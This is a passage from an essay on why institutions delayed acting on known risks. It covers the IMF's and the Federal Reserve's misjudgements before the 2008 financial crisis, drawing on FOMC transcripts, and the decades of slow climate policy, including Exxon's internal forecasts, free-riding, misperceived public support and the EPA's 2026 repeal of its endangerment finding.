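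The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has no power over American banks, but it is supposed to warn governments about financial risks. From 2004 until mid-2007, it mostly praised the American system. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed this on groupthink, "intellectual capture" by the authorities the staff were supposed to assess, and a belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major crisis. Staff ignored or misread much of the data they had, so missing data was not a core cause. They also paid little attention to a 2005 warning from the IMF's own chief economist.

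IMF staff were often more critical of smaller countries. They warned Ireland that its banks were exposed to an overheated property market but did not discuss such risks with the UK, although the same unit covered both countries. The American government turned down repeated requests for a full assessment of its financial sector. Staff and managers told the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office that the US had not openly pressed them to change their message. But many staff thought there were limits to how much they could criticise the largest shareholders, and several senior staff told the office that strong dissent could "ruin one's career". Staff had a motive to blame the IMF's culture for mistakes that were partly their own, but the contrast between Ireland and the UK does not depend on their memories.

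### The Commission's three answers

The Inquiry Commission could not agree on a single explanation. Its six members appointed by Democrats concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that regulators had ample power in many areas but "chose not to use it". They blamed a widespread faith that markets would correct themselves. They also blamed political pressure, noting that the financial industry spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008.

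Three of the four Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, replied that American lobbying and deregulation could not be the main cause of the credit and housing bubbles, because several European countries had similar bubbles under different regulators. They emphasised cheap credit from abroad and banks that had all made the same bets.

This comparison shows that a housing bubble can form without American politics, but lenient regulation could still have made its consequences worse. The IMF's evaluators give some support for that. They report that the IMF urged Canada and Germany to remove "impediments" to financial innovation, and that some of those impediments later helped protect the two countries from the triggers of the crisis.

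The remaining Republican appointee, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy for encouraging loans to people with weak credit, especially through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. The other three Republican appointees disagreed that this was the main cause. If Wallison is right, officials still had a political incentive to leave the lending alone, both because home ownership was popular and because of pressure from the banks.

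### Were the mistaken beliefs convenient?

Regulators may have sincerely believed the system was safe because doubting it would have been against their interests. Cheng and colleagues raise this possibility about the managers they studied. If pay had distorted the managers' judgement, they would have been as confident with their own money as with their employers', so researchers could not tell from property records whether pay was the cause.

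*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) reports an experiment in which experienced bank loan officers assessed real loan applications under different pay schemes. They rated the same loans as less risky when they were paid for approving loans than when their pay depended on how the loans turned out. This is direct evidence that incentives can change a professional's assessment of risk, though the officers may also have given ratings that justified the decisions that paid best.

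The property records are consistent with such an effect. Managers whose firms issued mortgage securities did 6 percentage points worse on their own homes than managers whose firms bought the securities. People at the firms that fared worst in the crisis also did worse than those at the firms that fared best. But optimists may have been more likely to take jobs selling these securities, and the analysts and lawyers, whose pay did not depend on mortgages, also lost money by trading homes.

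The evidence about regulators is less direct. If self-interest had not influenced their beliefs, their mistakes should have been equally likely to favour the strong and the weak. The IMF's mistakes favoured its most powerful members, and according to Siddique, officials at the Fed discounted the unwelcome findings. However, Greenspan's confidence in markets long predated the housing boom, and there is little sign that he gained personally from it. In October 2008 he told Congress he had been wrong to assume that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their shareholders. His belief was popular with banks, home buyers and politicians, so he had little reason to question it before the losses came.

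The two accounts therefore apply to different decisions. Regulators knew about abusive lending and could have restricted it, so incentives and ideology explain the delay better than ignorance does. But they seem to have misjudged how a fall in house prices would affect the banks, as did many people with their own money at risk. More mortgage data alone would not have corrected that mistake, since officials who had such data found reasons to discount it.

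Barth, Caprio and Levine propose a "Sentinel", an independent body of experts that could demand any information regulators hold and publish its assessment, but could not make rules. Its members would not have to defend their own policies or please banks. If it had existed before the crisis, its members might still have shared the common belief about house prices, but they could have published the figures from Countrywide in 2005, when Fed officials were still arguing about them in private.

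## What did the Federal Reserve's committee understand in 2007 and 2008?

The transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) record what the Federal Reserve's most senior officials told each other about housing and banks. Much of the other evidence about what American regulators believed before the crash is indirect, or comes from officials explaining themselves afterwards. The committee meets eight times a year to set the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. The Fed's governors and the presidents of its twelve regional banks attend.

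### Worries about house prices in June 2005

In June 2005, a year before American house prices stopped rising, the committee spent much of a two-day meeting discussing whether they were too high. The first staff presentation in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee June 29-30, 2005 Presentation Materials* is titled "Is Housing Overvalued?" *The FOMC Debates the Housing Bubble in 2005* (Calculated Risk, 2011) quotes Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, telling his colleagues that building and price rises in parts of Florida were "clearly, in my view, unsustainable".

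Golub, Kaya and Reay (2014) studied the committee's transcripts in *What Were They Thinking?* and summarised their findings on the economics website VoxEU. They report that in June 2005 some staff thought houses might be overvalued by as much as 20%. Susan Bies, a governor, warned that lenders were starting to return to risky past practices, and Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed wondered about untested credit derivatives. Other staff replied that rising home equity, the share of a house's value not owed to a lender, had supported mortgage quality. Michael Moskow of the Chicago Fed found the information "comforting". By the end of the second day Bies was "not overly concerned", because she thought the banks' profits and capital gave them a huge cushion.

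The reassurance about home equity depended on the prices that the committee was questioning. Suppose a family borrowed $190,000 to buy a $200,000 house that is now priced at $240,000, giving them $50,000 of equity. If that price is 20% too high, a return to the justified price would take away $40,000 of their equity. If houses in general were overpriced by that much, the same correction would lower prices by about 17%, more than in the worst case that Lehman Brothers' analysts considered that August. The committee had heard both that prices might be too high and that high prices were protecting lenders, but nobody connected these points in the passages that Golub and colleagues quote.

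### Cleaning up after a bubble

The minutes of the June meeting showed that the committee would not use monetary policy to deflate a possible housing bubble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed Won't Target Housing Market*. Golub and colleagues trace this to a belief shared by Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who succeeded him as chairman in 2006. Both thought that central banks struggle to identify bubbles, that bursting one deliberately may do harm, and that central banks can limit the damage after a bubble bursts by itself. The Fed's success after technology shares fell in 2001 had strengthened this belief. But the technology boom, unlike the housing boom, had not relied on heavy borrowing and securitisation.

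The belief that the Fed could clean up after a crash made accurate forecasts of house prices less useful. In the simple model from the first section, a 10% chance of losing 100 justified spending 4 on prevention. A committee that expects to clean up four-fifths of the damage expects to lose only 20, so the same 10% chance justifies spending no more than 2. It would spend 4 only if it thought the chance of a crash was above 20%. The Fed's committee misjudged how much damage a crash would do as well as how likely it was.

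This explains well why the committee did not raise interest rates to stop the boom, since higher rates hurt every borrower. It explains less well why the Fed did not tighten the rules for mortgage lenders, which would have been a much more targeted measure.

### Routine, or capture and ideology?

Golub and colleagues also counted how often the transcripts mention the riskiest financial instruments. Members hardly mentioned collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and credit default swaps from 2004 to 2006, while the markets for them grew enormously. Mentions jumped in 2007, then fell in 2008 as members turned from diagnosing the crisis to containing it. The committee mentioned the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management only twice from 1999 to 2006, both times in passing, although Governor Laurence Meyer had called it an important episode to study.

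They blame the committee's routines for much of this. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, usually from prepared remarks. Discussion centred on the Greenbook, the staff's economic forecast, and more than 60% of members' comments on it in 2005–2007 were supportive. The model behind the forecast had only a limited financial sector. In September 2007 the research director, David Stockton, said that much of what had happened in financial markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models".

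The Fed's bank supervisors also rarely attended the committee's meetings. The committee named their division only eight times between 1996 and 2007, about once every twelve meetings. In March 2008 Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed welcomed some of them to the meeting and suggested inviting supervisors more often.

Low counts do not prove that the Fed as a whole ignored these subjects. The committee's job was to set interest rates, and supervisors discussed lending outside its meetings, as Sabeth Siddique did when he presented alarming figures from the largest lenders in 2005. But this supports the complaint about separate divisions, because the committee rarely talked about the loans when it discussed the economy, and the officials who heard about them were often not part of that discussion.

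Golub and colleagues reject several other explanations. They argue against regulatory capture by pointing out that there is no evidence of bribery or corruption and that the Fed's staff are respected professionals. They argue against free-market ideology by citing the variety of opinions on the committee and former colleagues' praise for Greenspan's flexibility. They also doubt that abstract academic models misled the committee, because its discussions were pragmatic.

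These replies are less convincing than their evidence about routine. A regulator can adopt an industry's outlook without taking a bribe, and they concede that the Fed may have suffered from this "cognitive capture". The praise for Greenspan dates from 2005, before the crash tested his views. If the staff's model left out most of finance and members usually agreed with the staff's forecast, the model probably affected what members noticed, even if their conversation was practical.

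### What the committee learned in 2007

On 7 August 2007, members saw a chart showing that the newest subprime loans were going bad faster than earlier ones had at the same age (Federal Reserve, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee August 7, 2007 Presentation Materials*). One participant said that they seemed to be "repeatedly surprised" by how much the markets had deteriorated. The committee kept the federal funds rate at 5.25% and predicted that the economy would probably continue to expand at a moderate pace (Federal Reserve, *FOMC statement*, 2007).

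Three days later the Fed was supplying banks with large amounts of cash. On 17 August the committee said in a Federal Reserve statement that the risks to growth had "increased appreciably", and it cut the rate by half a percentage point on 18 September. We can therefore compare the same people before and after they learned of the problem, and once they had, they acted within weeks. But cash and lower rates help banks, so we can't infer from this response that the Fed would have been as quick to restrict their lending. It did not issue its broad rules on mortgages until July 2008.

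The transcript of the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 18, 2007* shows that William Dudley, who ran the Fed's market operations in New York, already had an explanation for how subprime losses of perhaps $100 billion to $200 billion could have caused such broad distress. He said that highly rated securities linked to subprime loans had performed badly, so investors stopped trusting similar products, including some that had nothing to do with housing. Banks then had to keep loans they had meant to sell, and they lent less to each other because they did not know how much cash they would need.

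He still thought American banks were healthy. Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed had read in a staff briefing that the largest banks could absorb even bigger commitments than they expected, with a figure of $1 trillion for five of them. Dudley agreed that the banks should cope, with one or two exceptions, but warned that nobody could be certain.

Stockton's remarks showed that the staff remembered 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed, mostly as a year when their forecast was too gloomy. He read out their September 1998 forecast, which predicted a sharp slowdown, and then their forecast from six months later, which described an economy of "remarkable dynamism". He also reminded members of 1990 and 2000, when the staff had wrongly expected the economy to avoid a recession. The 1998 rescue worked well enough that forecasters could wrongly conclude from it that they shouldn't react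 strongly to the trouble in financial markets in 2007.

### Did anyone connect mortgages to the banks?

Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz argue that the committee never connected the parts of the crisis. Their working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, preceded a 2017 article and applies topic modelling to the committee's transcripts from 2000 to 2008. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together across many texts, such as "mortgage", "lender" and "default", and treats each group as a topic. It then estimates how much of each text belongs to each topic, so researchers can see which subjects dominated.

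They found that the language of macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, dominated the meetings throughout. Members discussed the housing market, subprime mortgages and the financial instruments built from those mortgages separately. They relied on macroeconomic theory to interpret events, and the researchers think this made it hard to connect these subjects.

A topic model tracks which words people use, but it can miss the argument they are making. It may not distinguish a speaker who explains how bad mortgages could bankrupt an insurer from one who talks about mortgages and then about insurance. Fligstein and colleagues therefore also read the transcripts closely, and they think this reading supports the model's results. Even so, "never" is too strong, because Dudley had made the connection in detail by December 2007.

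The transcript of the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 11, 2007* includes an explanation of why the safest slices of CDOs were in danger. Suppose five pools of mortgages lose 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%, an average of 10%, and each pool has a slice that fails when losses reach 11%. Two of the five slices fail. If every pool loses five percentage points more, the average rises to 15% and the smallest loss is 11%, so all five slices fail. Average mortgage losses have risen by half, but a CDO made from these slices has gone from losing two-fifths of its value to losing all of it.

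Dudley illustrated this with a study by the bank UBS of CDOs issued in 2006 and 2007. If subprime losses were about 11%, CDOs made from lower-rated slices would lose around 20%, and their safest parts would lose almost nothing. If subprime losses were 50% higher than that, the losses on those CDOs would triple, and the safest parts would lose about half their value. He then described the damage to banks, bond insurers, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and concluded that the CDO market was "fully implicated in the housing crisis".

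Losses 50% higher would be about 16.5%. Lehman's analysts had estimated in August 2005 that mortgage losses would reach 17.1% if house prices fell for three years, more than two years before Dudley told the committee what such losses would do to CDOs. People in 2005 could have done the same calculation for the CDOs that already existed, though not for those of 2006 and 2007.

Other members heard Dudley's presentation and were less alarmed. Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed thought the effects on the wider economy were limited so far and concentrated in a few regions. He quoted one of his bank's directors as saying, "The crunch on Wall Street has not hit Main Street." Regional bankers told him they were trying to win customers from the big banks. Their accounts may well have been true, but these bankers had avoided the big banks' riskiest financing and so could tell him little about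 the firms most likely to fail. Plosser also called the banks' losses a "necessary and healthy part of the process toward stabilization".

Abolafia (2020), a sociologist who studied the same transcripts, argues in *Stewards of the Market* that the committee's doubts came partly from a belief in self-correcting markets and from habits of thought that had served it in calmer times. Plosser's remark fits that argument and counts against the claim that ideology mattered little. Abolafia also credits the committee with learning and improvising as the crisis grew. Some members were candid about their difficulties, including one who said at the December meeting that he was confused and didn't understand the situation.

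Even Dudley thought that most of the troubled firms had probably come to light by December and that fear was diminishing, but Bear Stearns collapsed three months later.

### Facts the Fed did not have

In 2005 the committee's main problem was unconnected facts, meaning that somebody at the Federal Reserve had them but the committee had not combined them with what else it knew. Once the crisis began, some facts were also missing, meaning that nobody at the Federal Reserve had them.

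In September 2007 Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed asked how much banks normally lent each other for longer than one night. Dudley had no figures, but he could see that overnight lending had grown by about 20% and inferred that banks had stopped making longer loans. The banks could not estimate how many assets they would soon have to take back, so the Fed could not have found out by asking them.

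The Levy Institute's *Lending Blind* lists similar gaps in the Fed's knowledge, as shown in the 2008 transcripts. In January, Dudley described "quite a bit of cloudiness" about the true condition of the bond insurers. In June, three months after Bear Stearns failed, a supervisor at the New York Fed still had no hard numbers on what the run on the firm had consisted of. The Fed also lent to investment banks and learned only afterwards what collateral they had given. These gaps were partly due to a lack of capacity, because the Fed had authority over companies that owned banks, while the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the big investment banks.

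Members did not disagree because they lacked facts. In June, Fed staff told them that Lehman Brothers was under the most stress of the investment banks, but that its lenders had generally been patient, partly because the Fed was offering investment banks emergency loans. In August, James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed argued that systemic risk, the danger of failures spreading through the financial system, had dropped "dramatically and possibly to zero". Plosser and Lacker strongly agreed with him, but Janet Yellen of the San Francisco Fed and Frederic Mishkin, a governor, disagreed.

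Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts* names five people who broadly understood the situation that year: Dudley, Yellen, Mishkin, Rosengren and the governor Donald Kohn. They attended the same meetings as the colleagues who did not understand it. The economist who made the list already knew the outcome and shared the five's views, so the difference may have been less clear than he suggests. He wonders whether an older style of chairman, who heard each side in private and then imposed a decision, would have done better than Bernanke, who sought consensus. Such a chairman would have helped only if he had been right, and Greenspan, a dominant chairman, had believed in cleaning up after bubbles.

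### The day after Lehman failed

Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, missed the committee's meeting on 16 September 2008 because of the trouble at the insurer AIG, Bernanke said in opening remarks reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*. Dudley reported that investors now saw the debt of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs as much riskier than two days earlier, according to Crane Data. Yet The Hill's *Transcripts show Fed shock at ’08 collapse* reports that some officials speculated that the damage might not spread beyond New York or the financial sector. The committee voted unanimously to keep the federal funds rate at 2% and did not cut it until 8 October.

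At that meeting, Bernanke said he was "decidedly confused and very muddled" about when the government should rescue a failing firm. Ideally, he said, it would settle the terms of rescues before a crisis, but "we don't have those things in place". He was describing a lack of preparation, which better information about Lehman would not have fixed.

Keeping the rate at 2% is also weak evidence that members misunderstood the crisis. Some were worried about inflation after that summer's high oil prices, and one day of market turmoil gave them little new information about the economy. The economics blog New Monetarism (2014) argues that the committee's rate decisions during most of 2008 mattered little for the crisis. Members' comments are better evidence than the vote, and many of those comments were far too optimistic about how well the damage could be contained.

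### What the transcripts can hide

Everyone at these meetings knew that the public would eventually read their words. Until October 1993, members believed the Fed erased its meeting recordings after preparing the minutes. Greenspan then revealed that the archives held full transcripts, and the Fed soon agreed to publish past and future ones. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) uses this change as a natural experiment and finds that meetings then became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers.

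New members have more of a reputation to build than experienced ones, so Hansen and colleagues compared the two groups to separate the effect of publication from changes in the economy. After 1993, newcomers prepared more, using more numbers and covering more topics when they discussed the economy. When the committee discussed interest rates, newcomers interrupted less and used less dissenting language. But they also gained influence over what their colleagues discussed, so Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity.

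Publishing the committee's discussions may therefore have contributed to the scripted style that Golub and colleagues blame for complacency. If so, the 2005 meeting might have gone differently without a public record. Greenspan warned Congress in 1993 that members would not raise half-formed ideas that would soon become public, and in 2005 the possibility that all the risky loans might fail together was still a half-formed idea.

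The publication of transcripts probably gave members little reason to hide a firm belief that a crash was coming, since anyone who predicted it would have looked wise when the transcript appeared. A member with vaguer doubts had less reason to speak, because being wrong alone is more embarrassing than being wrong with everyone else. The transcripts are therefore good evidence that few members confidently expected disaster, but weaker evidence that few were worried.

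Fear of causing a panic could also keep people quiet. In March 2008 Geithner told the committee that nothing was more dangerous than feeding concerns about the basic strength of the financial system. A member who agreed might have kept his worst fears to himself even if he had expected the transcript never to be published.

The largest gap in the public record concerns the Board of Governors, which approved many of the emergency loans but, as the Levy Institute points out, does not release transcripts of its own meetings. In December 2008 Lacker complained that the Board had informed the committee about one large lending programme without meaningfully consulting it. New Monetarism argues that the Board and the New York Fed held effective power, while the presidents of the other regional banks had little influence on the big decisions. The committee's transcripts are therefore least complete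 on the most important decisions, such as whether to rescue Lehman and AIG.

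## Why has action on climate change taken decades?

The Federal Reserve acted within weeks of learning, in August 2007, that credit markets were in trouble. Governments have responded far more slowly to climate change. The first official warnings came in 1965, when a panel of scientists told US President Lyndon Johnson that the carbon dioxide in the air might rise by about 25% by 2000, perhaps enough to change the climate markedly. The panel suggested exploring ways to reflect more sunlight, such as scattering bright particles over the oceans, but did not propose burning less fuel.

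The table lists later warnings and what governments did next. Most of the warnings come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to assess the research.

| Year | What scientists told governments | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | An American committee under Jule Charney estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, and probably by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C | The US Congress asks for another study |
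| 1990 | The IPCC expects about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions keep growing | In 1992 rich countries adopt a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels |
| 1995 | The IPCC announces that it can detect a human effect on temperature | In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol requires rich countries to cut emissions by about 5%, but the US never ratifies it |
| 2007 | The IPCC calls the warming "unequivocal" | In 2009 the US House passes a cap on emissions, and the Senate never votes on it |
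| 2013 | The IPCC finds it extremely likely that people have caused most of the warming since 1950 | In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries set their own targets, with no penalty for missing them |

Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that commissioned the Charney report, wrote in its foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

### Was the science good enough to act on?

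Poor science does not seem to explain why governments waited, because most early forecasts of warming still look sound. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, cite a check by Hausfather and colleagues (2020) of 18 projections that academic and government scientists published between 1970 and 2007. These projections averaged 0.19°C of warming per decade, close to what has happened.

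Their average "skill score" was 69%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than predicting no warming. Roughly, if a model predicted 1.0°C of warming and the world warmed by 0.8°C, its error is 0.2°C. That is a quarter of the 0.8°C error from predicting no warming, so the model scores 75%.

The IPCC's 1990 forecast was among the less accurate ones. Warming has been nearer 0.2°C per decade than the 0.3°C it predicted, partly because some greenhouse gases accumulated more slowly than the IPCC had assumed. An error of that size might have changed how strict the best policy was, but it would hardly have changed whether a policy was needed.

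Until the 1990s, however, nobody could reliably tell human-caused warming from natural swings in temperature. Until about 1995, a government could defend waiting for proof before spending money. But people have released more than half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1990, so that defence applies to less than half of those emissions.

Governments also overestimated the cost of replacing fossil fuels. Electricity from large solar plants became more than 80% cheaper during the 2010s, which few official forecasters expected. In the simple model from the first section, overestimating the cost of acting delays action just as underestimating the danger does, so this mistake was an epistemic cause of the delay. But solar power became cheap largely because Germany, China and a few other countries subsidised it while it was still expensive. If every government had waited for the price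 to drop, it would have dropped much later.

### Exxon's forecasts and its public statements

Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, understood the problem as well as governments did. Supran and colleagues collected 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's scientists, and found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners. Ten of the 16 were statistically consistent with later temperatures, as were two more after the researchers adjusted for errors in the projected greenhouse gases. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade and had a skill score, a measure of accuracy, of 67%.

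Managers saw some of this work. The Exxon scientist James Black briefed the company's management committee in 1977. A 1982 briefing, which circulated widely among managers, contained a graph implying that 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.3°C more than 450 parts per million. In 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of those two concentrations would differ, because "the models simply are not that good".

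An internal Exxon memo from 1988 proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as resting on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". Exxon's own scientists had given their managers warming projections with a margin of error of 21%, compared with 16% for independent researchers, and neither range included zero human-caused warming.

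Exxon's statements encouraged voters and politicians to think that scientists were less sure than they were. This differed from the concealment in Wuhan, where local officials kept facts from Beijing, because five of the 12 documents with projections were scientific publications and governments had similar forecasts from their own advisers.

The documents show that executives received accurate forecasts, but not that they believed them. Raymond and Tillerson may have persuaded themselves to doubt the forecasts, like the loan officers who rated the same loans as safer when they earned more by approving them. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some lawsuits against oil companies, but the forecasts they assessed are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

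Manufactured doubt can outlast agreement among scientists because most people learn what scientists think from journalists, advertisements and politicians, not from scientific papers. If a television programme always invites one climate scientist and one sceptic, its viewers may think researchers are evenly divided long after nearly all of them agree. The doubt therefore delayed action by distorting what people believed, although companies had a financial incentive to spread it.

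How much delay the doubt campaigns caused is harder to say. *Reply to Loh and Ren* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) reports that 73% of Americans and 86% of people worldwide believe climate change is happening. If the campaigns explained the whole difference, they would have lowered American belief by 13 percentage points. This crude estimate could understate their effect, because they also reached people outside the US and may have left believers less worried. It could also overstate it, because some Americans would have rejected the science without oil companies' influence.

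A 13-point difference could have decided a close vote. The House passed its 2009 bill by 219 votes to 212, and supporters in the Senate did not have the 60 votes they needed. But senators from coal states had reasons besides doubt to oppose it. In 2010 Joe Manchin, the Democratic governor of West Virginia, won a Senate seat after running an advertisement in which he shot a copy of the bill with a rifle. Doubt may have prevented the US from passing a national climate law around 2010, but it can explain much less of the delay in countries such as Germany and Japan, where fewer people denied climate change.

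### Free-riding abroad and losers at home

Many economists would expect delay even if everyone accepted the science. Imagine 20 equal countries in which cutting one tonne of emissions costs 50 and prevents 200 of damage, spread evenly over all of them. A country that cuts a tonne alone pays 50 and avoids 10 of damage. If all 20 cut a tonne, each pays 50 and avoids 200. Each country therefore does best if the others cut and it doesn't, a problem known as free-riding.

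In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would commit the US to emissions cuts without also committing developing countries such as China, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The vote included senators who accepted the science, so doubt about it cannot explain all of the American reluctance. Some senators may have cared more about factories and mines in their own states than about China's emissions, and found China a convenient argument.

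Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that the main obstacle is conflict within countries between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers. If free-riding were the main obstacle, they reasoned, governments would act when others acted and do little without a treaty that punished shirkers. They found neither pattern. For example, the European Union started its emissions market in 2005 even though President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001.

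Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that standard models of free-riding imply neither pattern, so the tests are uninformative. Suppose that in the example of the 20 countries, some tonnes cost only 5 to cut. Each country gains 10 from cutting one of these tonnes, so it will cut them whatever the others do, even without a treaty. A free-riding country can therefore adopt some climate policy and ignore its neighbours' choices, but it will cut only the cheap tonnes, far fewer than would be best for everyone.

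In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) still maintained that the evidence for free-riding is missing. Kennard and Schnakenberg's objection is logically correct, but it makes free-riding harder to test, because the theory then fits much of what governments do.

Comparing how much each country does is a better test of the free-riding explanation. If countries are free-riding, a large one should do more than a small one, because it suffers more of the damage from its own emissions. Sweden produces about 0.1% of the world's emissions and has taxed carbon since 1991, now at more than 100 euros a tonne. The US produces more than 10% and has no national carbon price. Domestic politics explains this difference better, because Sweden has almost no oil or coal producers to oppose a tax. However, Sweden long charged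 its manufacturers a much lower rate because they compete with foreign firms, so its government also worried about what other countries were doing.

*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* divides the emissions cuts pledged by the rest of the world by those pledged by the US. A high ratio would make it hard to claim that other countries are leaving the cuts to the US. It would not show what they would have pledged if the US had pledged nothing, or whether any of them will keep their pledges.

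Free-riding and domestic conflict are both problems of incentives, and better climate forecasts would do little to solve either. They need different remedies. A charge on imports from countries without a carbon price makes free-riding less attractive, while a coal region is more likely to accept a climate policy that pays for new jobs there.

### Do people know how many others want action?

People who understand climate change can still underestimate how many others support acting on it. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports a survey of more than 6,000 Americans about policies such as a carbon tax and a requirement for renewable electricity. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the policies, but on average people guessed only 37% to 43% did.

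In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), Andre, Boneva and colleagues found a similar gap across 125 countries. They asked nearly 130,000 people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes, but people estimated that only 43% of others in their country would. In addition, 89% wanted their government to do more.

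Underestimating public support can block action that most people want. Suppose 70 of 100 people would campaign for a carbon tax if they expected a majority to join them, but each believes that only 40 would. Nobody campaigns, and the silence seems to confirm the low estimate. A politician who makes the same mistake will think that supporting the tax would lose her the next election. Her incentive to wait then depends on a false belief, which an accurate poll could correct. A poll would not remove the incentive to free-ride, because people who know that everyone else will act can still gain by leaving the work to them.

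Scientific consensus does not remove this obstacle either, because people cannot learn from climate research what their neighbours think. Someone can accept every finding of the IPCC and still believe she is in a minority.

But the low guesses may be better forecasts of votes than they appear. Voters in Washington State, which is more Democratic than the country as a whole, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. About 41% and 43% voted yes, close to Americans' guesses about national support and far below the support they express in polls. Oil companies spent heavily against the 2018 proposal, and some environmental groups opposed the earlier one. In 2024 the state's voters kept a different carbon-pricing law, with about 62% voting against its repeal. Support for a new carbon price seems to shrink once opponents talk about fuel bills, and to recover somewhat after the price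 has been in force for a while.

Correcting the misperception would probably help most with policies that have no obvious cost to voters, such as building solar farms on public land, and with politicians who are already willing to act. The misperception probably held back carbon taxes less than the surveys suggest, because many of the supporters people overlook would not vote for one. Sinclair and colleagues similarly think it may be more effective to get people who already believe in climate change to act than to persuade the 14% or so who deny it.

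### Similar beliefs in Canada and the UK

In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of people in both Canada and the UK called climate change a major threat to their country. Yet between 1990 and 2023, greenhouse gas emissions roughly halved in the UK and rose by about 14% in Canada. Canada's population grew faster, but its emissions per person still fell by only about a fifth, compared with about three-fifths in the UK.

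Public belief can explain little of this difference, and who stood to lose from cutting emissions explains more. The British coal industry had mostly collapsed by the mid-1990s, for reasons largely unrelated to the climate, so few miners remained to oppose a ban on coal power. The country's last coal power station closed in 2024. Over the same period Canada became one of the world's largest oil producers, and whole provinces depend on the revenue.

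Even a leader who knows the subject well may end a climate policy, as happened in Canada. The government introduced a carbon tax on consumers' fuel in 2019 and returned most of the money to households as rebates. Mark Carney, a former central banker who had been the United Nations' envoy on climate finance, became prime minister in March 2025 and ended the tax within weeks, before an election. He kept the carbon price for large industrial emitters.

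Canada's carbon tax was unpopular partly because many Canadians were mistaken about the size of their rebates. But Mildenberger and colleagues found in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022) that telling people the true amount did little to win them over. Drivers saw the tax every time they bought petrol, whereas the rebate arrived four times a year.

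### How the US dropped its endangerment finding

The US government reversed its climate policy in 2026 without having to show that the science was wrong. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate air pollution from new vehicles that endangers public health or welfare. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Act, and in 2009 the EPA found that six of them were dangerous. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limits on emissions from cars, power plants and oil wells. Courts repeatedly rejected challenges to it, most recently in 2023, according to The Independent's *What to know about EPA decision to revoke a scientific finding*.

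In July 2025, the EPA proposed repealing its 2009 endangerment finding, relying partly on a report by five researchers who questioned how severe the effects of climate change are. The proposal received more than 570,000 comments. When the EPA finalised the repeal on 12 February 2026, it relied far more on legal arguments than on rejecting climate science, according to *Trump repeals EPA’s ability to regulate climate pollution* (Nilsen, 2026). Mondaq's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* adds that the agency discussed a scientific basis for the repeal but took care not to rely on it.

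The EPA gave two main arguments for repealing its 2009 endangerment finding, according to National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). It claims that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to protect the global climate. It also claims the standards are futile, because ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the global climate by 2100.

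The futility argument is free-rider reasoning. American road vehicles produce roughly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. All the world's emissions could be divided into 30 or so parts of that size, and if the same argument were applied to each, nobody would cut anything. Someone can accept every finding of the IPCC and still make this argument.

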